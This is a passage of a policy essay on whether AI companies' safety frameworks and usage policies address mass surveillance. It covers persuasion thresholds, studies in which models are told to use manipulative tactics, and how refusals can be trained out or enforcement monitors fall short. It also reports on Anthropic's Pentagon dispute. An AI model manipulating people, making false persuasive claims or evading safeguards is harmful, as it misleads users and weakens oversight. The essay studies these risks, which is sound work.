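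North Korea's regime has come closest to permanence without AI. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, through a famine and two successions, in a country with few computers. Isolation and ruthlessness seem to be the main reasons it has lasted.

#### Whether institutions would adapt in time

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a new species. Aalborg University, which assigns the essay to students, summarises it as claiming that AI's effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions are enough to keep humans in control. If so, courts, legislatures and the press should have time to deal with surveillance as they have with other technologies.

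Institutions sometimes do adapt to slow harms, as when the United States ended its bulk collection of phone records, though the programme had by then run for well over a decade. The argument that institutions will adapt is weakest where surveillance does the most damage, because a government that can identify every journalist's source and every judge's private opinions is weakening the press and the courts, which were supposed to respond.

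Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly in high-stakes settings because mistakes there have serious consequences. A repressive government doesn't suffer those consequences when it questions the wrong person. Hangzhou made its announcement about DeepSeek-R1 within weeks of the model's release.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is a poor basis for ignoring surveillance. It lists mass surveillance and authoritarianism among the risks that become more important if AI is a normal technology, because they come from people using AI for their own ends. A legal scholar writes in Jotwell that the essay's case against drastic regulation doesn't extend to laws about harms that AI already causes. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI companies largely about what to do in advance. They would put more effort into making society resilient, and that effort has to come before institutions fail.

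The argument from irreversibility therefore still applies, but it is weaker. With ordinary capabilities, the likely harm is a dictatorship that lasts a few decades longer than it otherwise would. Humanity would recover from that, so the harm counts as irremediable only if OpenAI takes the point of view of individuals, such as a 40-year-old who lives under the government for the rest of her life.

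### Other units of severity

If counting deaths and dollars doesn't capture this kind of harm, a company needs another measure. The number of people a system monitors is the easiest to obtain, but it is a bad guide to harm. By that measure, a spam filter that reads a billion people's email would be worse than the American phone-records programme, which covered well over 100 million people, and both would be far worse than the repression of 13 million people in Xinjiang.

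If we ranked cases by the number of people a government detains, Xinjiang would come first, with common estimates of about a million. But only the government knows how many of them it would have detained without the software. The number can also fall as repression becomes more effective. In the example of the 100 marchers, one arrest silenced everybody, and a government that people fear enough may not need to arrest anyone.

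Counting lost years of freedom would capture that fear as well as imprisonment. If surveillance keeps a dictatorship of 50 million people in place for 25 extra years, they lose 1.25 billion years of political freedom in total. If losing a year of political freedom is only 1% as bad as losing a year of life, that is equivalent to 12.5 million years of life, or over 300,000 deaths at 40 years each, which is far above OpenAI's threshold. But if one company's model was responsible for only a thousandth of the extra time, its share would be about 300 deaths, which is below the threshold. The result depends almost entirely on how bad losing a year of freedom is compared with losing a year of life, and on how much of the extra time the model caused, and nobody knows either number.

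A company could instead use ratings of whole countries. The V-Dem Institute, which studies democracy, classifies about half the world's countries as autocracies, and a company could set its threshold at a country's fall from one category to another. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of human influence, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These at least describe the right kind of harm. But ratings appear after the damage, and they can't isolate the effect of one model. A country already in the lowest category also can't fall any further, so China's treatment of the Uyghurs would barely change its rating.

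OpenAI could add imprisonment for dissent, belief or group membership to its definition without measuring every harm in a single unit, because the definition already joins deaths and dollars with an "or" and sets no exchange rate between them. At the exchange rate assumed earlier, 1,000 deaths are equivalent to 200,000 years in prison. A threshold of 200,000 years would include Xinjiang and exclude the American phone records.

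It would still miss a government that frightens everyone while imprisoning few people. For that case, someone at the company would have to judge whether people could still remove a government that used the model against them. No test could settle this, but OpenAI also relied on judgment when it rated ChatGPT agent.

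## Manipulation as a test of the selection criteria

Persuasion is the nearest thing to a precedent for a surveillance threshold. People have always tried to persuade each other, but AI makes persuasion much cheaper. The damage builds up slowly and depends on how many people are reached. OpenAI set a threshold for persuasion in 2023 and dropped it in April 2025. Google added its own five months later.

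### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

In the trial version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous AI. It rated models from Low to Critical on each risk and promised not to release any model rated above Medium. When OpenAI assessed GPT-4o in 2024, persuasion was the only category in which the model reached Medium, so it was the risk closest to blocking a release.

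OpenAI removed the persuasion category in 2025, writing that it did not fit the new criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. Persuasion seems to have failed the severity criterion, since it is hard to trace thousands of deaths to a propaganda campaign. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would stop testing for the risk before release and instead rely on terms of service that restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring customers' use of its models.

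Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that helps people fight AI-manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle disinformation, because persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon.

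The anonymous researcher was right about the ambiguity, because a chatbot that can spread a conspiracy theory can also talk someone out of one. He was too pessimistic about testing, since several groups have now measured persuasion fairly well. Radsch's objection applies most directly to surveillance. If the danger depends on who is listening and what government they live under, no single score for a model will measure it, so restoring the old threshold would not have addressed her concern either.

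Manipulation returned in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties, including those under a European code that lists manipulation as a risk. The framework describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, with examples of each, but gives manipulation only a short paragraph and no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. Most of its tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, so the novelty of the subject can't fully explain why manipulation has none.

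### Google's exploratory threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) announced its threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and Google kept it in version 3.1 of its framework the following April. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably follow. Google warns that the research is at an early stage and that the threshold may change a lot.

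For a model at this level, Google recommends protecting the parameters against theft by insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, but not the stronger protection it recommends for models that greatly speed up AI research. Its reasons are that the harm would arrive more slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale manipulation. Google now recommends the same level of security for weapons and cyberattacks, so only AI research gets a higher level than manipulation. However, Google has added a lower tier for models that could cause significant but not severe harm through weapons or loss of control, but not for manipulation.

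OpenAI and Google both consider how fast a harm arrives. OpenAI uses speed to help decide whether to track a risk, while Google uses it to decide how expensive the safeguards should be. Google's approach makes more sense, because a slow harm can be as bad as a fast one.

The companies are also concerned with different harms. OpenAI's definition centres on influence operations and election interference, while Google's threshold covers direct conversations between a person and a model (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*). OpenAI may therefore be right that testing a model reveals little about propaganda campaigns, and Google may be right that it can test how well a chatbot manipulates the person it is talking to.

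### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

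Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with ten times as much computing power in training adding about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from large amounts of text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believed to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. A model told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Giving the model personal information about the participant never added more than a point, which is somewhat reassuring about the risk of propaganda tailored to each voter.

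The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would most change the participant's mind, and sent that reply. With this help, Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B is the small open-weight model that appeared in the code of the Chinese monitoring tool.

This is a serious problem for a capability threshold, because a company tests a model before release, but anyone with modest resources can make a small open-weight model more persuasive afterwards. A company could apply the same extra training before testing, much as OpenAI removes refusals before it tests for biological risk. The company would then know more about its own model, but propagandists could still use another developer's model.

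In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, as well as professional canvassers and the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions in a text conversation, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

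| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 12.9 |

The AI seems to have won by writing more and faster. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information. In the 2025 experiments, about 30% of the claims from the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions were inaccurate. A developer that wanted a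 narrower test could measure how often its model makes false claims when a user asks it to persuade.

When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This makes persuasion look reversible, which counts against selecting it under OpenAI's criteria. But a campaign that changes people's minds the week before an election only needs the effect to last until they vote.

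### Finding an audience

A typical conversation in the 2026 study contained six replies from the AI. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, that would cost about a fifth of a cent, or roughly $2,000 for a million conversations. People's attention costs far more than the AI's replies. If a campaign had to pay people $12 an hour to talk for 14 minutes, the median length in the study, a million conversations would cost $2.8 million.

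Suppose one in 20 of those people switched their vote from one candidate to the other. Those 50,000 people would erase a 1% lead among 10 million voters. The one in 20 is a guess, since the study measured opinions on policies rather than votes. A national campaign could afford the bill, but it would have more trouble finding a million undecided voters willing to discuss politics with a chatbot, and doing so without anyone noticing. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that exposure to online content varies much more than its persuasiveness does, so the number of people reached can matter more than how persuasive the content is.

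Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, so an AI company that trained its chatbot to favour one political party would already have an audience. Google's manipulation threshold is about misuse of its models by others, so it is poorly suited to this case.

### Testing a model against Google's threshold

Google DeepMind measures manipulation with volunteers. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), it recruited 610 people in the UK. Some talked with a model that had instructions to win them over and a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The others read flashcards that argued for one side. Google DeepMind then compared the odds that people in each group changed their beliefs, signed a petition or donated money:

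odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

where p is the share who changed after talking with the model and q the share who changed after reading the cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 20% of the people who read the cards had changed their minds, a ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% of those who talked with the model did. Google DeepMind judged this to be below its alert threshold, the point at which it would look more closely, but did not publish the ratio that would trigger the alert. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close the model came.

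*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes a much larger version of the test, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model tried to influence their views on public policy, their choice between two fictitious investment funds, or their choice between two fictitious food supplements. It was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, where by one measure it did worse than the cards unless the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics. People in India responded differently from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tests a model's effect on British investors would therefore learn little about its effect on Indian patients.

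How often the model tried to manipulate people was also a poor guide to whether it succeeded. In conversations about policy, 30% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers told it to use such tactics, compared with 9% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet it was about equally effective in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion.

These tests are careful, but there is still a large gap between a changed survey answer and severe harm. Researchers can't ethically ruin someone's finances to close that gap, so Google has to use its judgment. It faces the same difficulty with biological weapons, since it can't let anyone build one as a test.

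xAI's test is far cruder. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company had Grok play a game in which it tried to trick another AI model into saying a secret word. Grok won 8% of the games, and xAI concluded that the model did not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion. But Grok 4.20 was one of the six models that, taken together, beat the debating champions. Measuring persuasion is possible, but a company can also choose a test that its model will fail.

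Having a manipulation threshold also did not make Google's model more cautious. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse, not whether they would succeed in persuading anyone. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost always refused. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, without a jailbreak, although Google was the only one of the three companies with a manipulation threshold. Because Gemini 3 Pro was below that threshold, Google's framework did not require the company to do anything about this.

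### What real campaigns used AI for

Influence campaigns rarely resemble a 14-minute debate. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, October 2026) describes two that OpenAI found among its users. Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranians also posted AI-written comments on social media, which appear to have attracted little attention.

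The campaigns spread furthest when they used a plausible institute or a publication that already had readers. An official denial shows that a claim spread, but not that many people believed it. Older campaigns also had trouble persuading people. A Russian company ran thousands of fake American accounts around the 2016 election, and researchers who later surveyed Twitter users found no evidence that seeing its posts had changed their opinions.

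Faking a document and writing an article are ordinary capabilities, and a test of how well a model argues would not have revealed either campaign. OpenAI found both campaigns by investigating accounts, which supports its preference for monitoring after release. But OpenAI can monitor only its own customers. When ChatGPT refused to help the Chinese operators with the Takaichi campaign, they went ahead without ChatGPT.

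### Adding surveillance in the same way

Google's example suggests that a company could add surveillance to its framework. Google added a threshold for manipulation, a slow harm that it did not fully know how to measure, labelled the threshold exploratory and began testing. It could do the same with a narrow surveillance threshold, such as one for a model's ability to identify pseudonymous writers who take care to hide their identity.

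A surveillance threshold might also require as little of Google as the manipulation threshold does. AI can already out-argue champion debaters and produce forgeries that governments have to deny, yet in February 2026 Google's best model was below the manipulation level that would prompt a closer look. If Google set the surveillance threshold equally high, a government could use a model well below it to read everyone's messages.

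Persuasion and surveillance also differ in ways that should affect the safeguards. Propaganda needs people's attention, and they can ignore it, ask a friend or listen to the other side, which can use the same AI. People under surveillance may not know about it and can't opt out, and they are no safer if a rival watches them too. The social defences that Google relies on to justify a lower level of security for manipulation would therefore be much weaker against surveillance. The harm from surveillance can also last longer, because police can keep a file for decades, while most of the AI's effect on opinions faded within ten months.

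Outsiders would also be less able to help with monitoring, because surveillance can stay secret. Propaganda has to appear in public to work, so journalists and researchers can find it even when the AI company can't.

Surveillance is easier to control than propaganda because few organisations have the data and police that mass surveillance and repression require, whereas almost anyone can attempt propaganda. An AI company can find out whether a customer is an interior ministry before it signs the contract, but it can't vet everyone who might want to write a misleading article.

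## Usage policies and government contracts

Companies that set no threshold for surveillance mostly say that they deal with it in their usage policies, the rules on what customers may do with their models. A good argument for this approach is that tests of a model can't show who will use it, while a usage policy applies to customers and a contract can specify the customer, the data and the purpose. If the rules were strict and companies could enforce them against governments, the lack of a threshold would hardly matter.

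Two disputes have tested usage policies in government contracts. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some of the services it sold to an Israeli military intelligence unit. In 2026 the American government blacklisted Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

### What the rules forbid

The table summarises the public rules as they stood at the end of 2025.

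| Company | What its rules forbid | Room for governments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tracking people's location, emotions or communications without consent; predictive policing; finding content for a government to censor | Looser terms for selected agencies |
| OpenAI | Monitoring or profiling people through their private information without authorisation; social scoring; predicting crime from personal traits alone | National-security and intelligence uses need OpenAI's approval |
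| Google | Tracking or monitoring people without their consent | Exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm |
| Meta (Llama models) | Collecting or inferring sensitive personal information without a legal right to it; espionage and military uses | Exception for defence and security agencies of the US and its allies |

Consent is an odd test for police work because nobody consents to a wiretap. Read literally, Google's rule would forbid the pursuit of a kidnapper as well as the monitoring of a whole city. Companies therefore need exceptions, but these mostly benefit the customers capable of mass surveillance. Meta's rule on personal information is too permissive, because it allows whatever the law allows, and Chinese law gives the police broad powers.

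Google has also given up its firmest promise on the subject. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, it published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google deleted the list in February 2025 and now promises to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to weigh benefits against risks. The old pledge was vague, since governments dispute what the norms are, but it gave employees who wanted Google to turn down a contract a clearer basis for objecting than a promise to weigh benefits against risks does.

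Anthropic has made its usage policy more detailed. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that the new version, in force since 12 November, draws on misuse the company saw over the past year, including surveillance, and that most of the changes clarify existing rules. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, still advises German software teams to take the rewritten surveillance section seriously, because a client or their own lawyers can now cite its explicit wording against them. This gives the policy some force inside companies that Anthropic never deals with directly. However, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) does not categorically exclude any industry, so a company that sells surveillance tools can be a customer if its use of Claude complies.

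The exceptions for governments are usually confidential, but Anthropic's became public through a lawsuit, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By January 2026, the terms for companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They still ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but did not rule out mass surveillance of people in other countries. This was deliberate, since Anthropic's chief executive supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

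### How companies enforce the rules

When a customer uses a model on the company's own servers, enforcement works in four stages:

1. The company trains the model to refuse certain requests.
2. Automated safeguards check requests and answers as they come in, and can block some of them.
3. Staff look for patterns across an account that no single request would reveal.
4. If they find a violation, Anthropic may warn the user, slow or limit their access, or end it.

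OpenAI caught the accounts promoting Chinese monitoring tools in this way. Each stage is weaker the further the model is from the company that made it.

Many businesses and agencies get their models through a cloud provider or another reseller. Anthropic's usage policy binds these customers and the people who use their products, but that does not let Anthropic see what they are doing. If a contractor builds a police database using Claude, the contractor knows what the database is for, but Anthropic may see little more than documents to summarise.

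Anthropic relies almost entirely on its contract to limit how Claude is used on the Pentagon's systems. Claude Gov, the version for national-security users, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores. Anthropic also can't alter the model or switch it off after delivery. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy on these systems "a purely contractual limit". If a military analyst asked Claude to go through Americans' bulk phone records, Anthropic would find out only if someone told it.

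An AI supplier that can't see how a customer uses its model has few ways to learn whether the customer is keeping to the terms other than asking, and asking is also risky. According to the Pentagon, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation during a conversation with a software supplier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed that the company had no objection to that use, and nobody has identified anything Anthropic did to stop it. The Pentagon nevertheless cited the conversation as a reason to treat the company as a security risk.

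A company that releases a model's weights cannot, in practice, enforce even its contract terms. Meta's licence forbids espionage, but Meta had no way to stop the developers of the Chinese monitoring tool whose code listed Llama 3.1 8B. Downloaded copies do keep the refusals that Meta trained into the model until someone trains them out.

### Whether models refuse

Refusals are the only safeguard that would still work on a classified network, so their reliability matters. Much less evidence has been published about how reliably models refuse surveillance requests than weapons requests. ChatGPT agent scored 98.5% for withholding private personal data, but that test used requests for information that the model should recognise as private. The score is little evidence of whether the model would refuse a ministry that supplies the messages and asks it to rank them by hostility to the government.

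Anthropic trains Claude on a written "constitution" that, according to company co-founder Jared Kaplan, includes respect for individual privacy and political freedom. Those principles are relevant to these harms, but a description of the training does not show how well Claude follows them.

The courts have examined one set of refusals of government requests, which came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The agency presumably had good reasons to ask about disease, so this was a false alarm of the kind that any strict safeguard will produce. The government later used the incident in court, which hurt Anthropic.

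A company could test whether its model refuses to help with repression by giving it the same task in three settings. In the first, a trade union asks the model to sort 1,000 messages by their attitude to a strike so that it can plan a meeting. In the second, an interior ministry asks for the same thing so that it can arrest the organisers. In the third, the ministry gives no reason. A good model would help the union and refuse the ministry in the second setting, but it would probably comply in the third, where the task looks exactly like market research. If so, a refusal rate of 99% on openly repressive requests would provide very little protection, because the ministry has no need to state its purpose, and the company would have to rely on knowing its customers.

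### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft knew that its customer was Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit and rough equivalent of the American NSA. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that the unit had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. The project's slogan within the unit was "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 the unit held about 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands, or roughly 200 million hours of audio. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes in Gaza and to find grounds for arresting people in the West Bank.

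This was mass surveillance by any definition, and it produced 200 million hours of audio, more than people could ever have listened to. A cheap language model could process all of it for about $5.4 million, at the audio price in the earlier cost model.

In May 2025, after protests by employees, Microsoft announced that it had reviewed its work for the Israeli military and found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, though it admitted that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. After the August report, it hired a law firm for a second review. The investigators worked from Microsoft's own accounts, contracts and emails, and did not open the unit's files because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They found support for parts of the story, including how much storage the military was using in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

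On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled services, including cloud storage and AI, for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country and had followed this principle for over two decades. The principle is broader than Anthropic's exclusion because it does not depend on the nationality of the people under surveillance.

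So a company can enforce its terms against a government, even the army of a close American ally in wartime. But Microsoft took about three years to act, and it acted because journalists had found sources inside the unit. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The Palestinians on the recordings probably gained very little from Microsoft's action, though the next government that wants to store a population's phone calls may find it a bit harder to get a supplier.

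### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

#### Two exclusions and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after an 18-month review. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms already contained the two exclusions at the time, and nobody in the government had called them a security risk.

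In the autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's platform for AI tools, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but refused to drop two of them.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defended the two exclusions on different grounds. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical for defence, but that today's models are too unreliable to run them, an objection that progress could remove. He opposed mass domestic surveillance because it is incompatible with democratic values and because AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a picture of anyone's life. This objection grows stronger as AI improves. A capability threshold fits the exclusion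 on weapons quite well, since both depend on what a model can do, but not the one on surveillance.

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI must allow "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said he had plenty of other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

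Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban those dealings.

The government's later behaviour was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, the official who had written the risk assessment emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the NSA had started using it.

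#### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Trump's order. The company accepted "all lawful purposes" and relied on other protections. The models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safeguards in place and security-cleared OpenAI staff involved, and the contract cited existing surveillance laws. If these protections work as OpenAI described them, OpenAI could see and block more than Anthropic could with Claude Gov.

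Citing existing laws in a contract adds no protection where those laws permit the surveillance. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* noted that OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon did not explicitly prohibit the department from using AI on records it had bought about Americans. Within days, after heavy criticism, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced new wording that ruled out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

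So the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI something close to the limit that it had punished Anthropic for. But OpenAI's wording bans deliberate surveillance, which leaves room for surveillance that an agency calls incidental. The NSA has long collected Americans' messages "incidentally" while targeting foreigners. In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he later apologised for the memo's tone. Nobody outside the two organisations can check who is right. Altman told his staff that they don't get to weigh in on whether a military operation was good or bad, according to a transcript obtained by CNBC and quoted by Techdirt.

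#### How two courts reached opposite results

Anthropic sued twice because, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), Hegseth had issued separate designations under two laws. One law covers the Pentagon's national-security systems, and companies can challenge decisions under it in an ordinary federal court. The other, passed in 2018, covers government information technology more broadly, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under it.

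Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
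| Is openly insisting on a contract term enough? | No, the law is about covert acts | Yes, hostile intent is unnecessary |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes |
| Result | Struck down the designation, Trump's ban and the order to contractors | The exclusion stands |

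Both rulings can be in force because each court ruled on an order that the other had no power to review. The courts' readings of the law are also compatible, since Congress wrote "adversary" in one law and "any person" in the other. Their findings about motive are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations at the same time, after the same quarrel, so it is difficult to see how one could be retaliation for speech and the other a neutral purchasing decision.

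In practice, the D.C. Circuit's ruling is enough on its own to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and with the same contractors on their other work. She also stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, but in her view it could not punish Anthropic as well.

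The judges disagreed about how dangerous Claude's restrictions were. At oral argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. But the government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so if unpredictability were the problem, the Pentagon would have to exclude every supplier.

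Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as a defence against "nefarious actors" who use deception, and objected that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

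Part of the majority's evidence against Anthropic was that the company builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped the model from doing things government users asked for. The court would have been less concerned about restrictions that existed only on paper. If the ruling stands, suppliers will have an awkward incentive to avoid effective safeguards, because safeguards that work well against government users will make a supplier easier to exclude.

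On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

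### How these commitments compare with a threshold

OpenAI's treatment of biological weapons provides a standard for judging the rules on surveillance.

A framework commits a company in advance by setting the trigger before there is a product to sell. Usage policies are easier to change, as Google showed when it deleted its pledge, and each government contract can depart from them. But a commitment's formal strength is a poor guide to whether a company will keep it under pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its framework's promise to pause if safeguards were not ready. That same month it kept a commitment that looked weaker, its exclusion on surveillance, despite threats that it estimated could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

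OpenAI spent months measuring what ChatGPT agent could do for an attacker and whether its safeguards worked. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model for security and performance before it goes onto the Pentagon's systems, without Anthropic's supervision. Those tests check whether the model does what the Pentagon wants. The court record describes no test of whether it would refuse to spy on Americans.

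An internal panel has to assess the safeguards before OpenAI launches a model with High biological capability. National-security uses also need OpenAI's approval, but the company has not published criteria for giving it. Anthropic's chief executive negotiated the surveillance terms himself, by email. He was evidently prepared to refuse, but a company needs a process that would work even under a chief executive less willing to do so.

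OpenAI published the evidence for its biological rating, including the inconclusive results. A lawsuit made the details of Anthropic's government terms public, and OpenAI has released only extracts from its contract.

The UK AI Security Institute tested ChatGPT agent's safeguards before launch by trying to break them. In the surveillance cases, outside review came after the event. Journalists exposed Unit 8200's archive, and the courts in Anthropic's case examined how the government had treated Anthropic as a supplier. Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon would have used Claude to surveil Americans.

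Companies could close much of this gap without a capability threshold. They could publish the limits in their government contracts and have a panel approve the contracts, neither of which requires testing the model. Some details would have to stay secret, but the wording of a ban on mass surveillance would not, as OpenAI showed by releasing part of its own.

### Whether a company should limit a lawful government

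Even if companies could enforce such limits perfectly, it isn't obvious that they should. Voters can remove a government, and courts and legislatures can restrain it, but nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that balancing the risks of military AI is a job for the president and the secretary.

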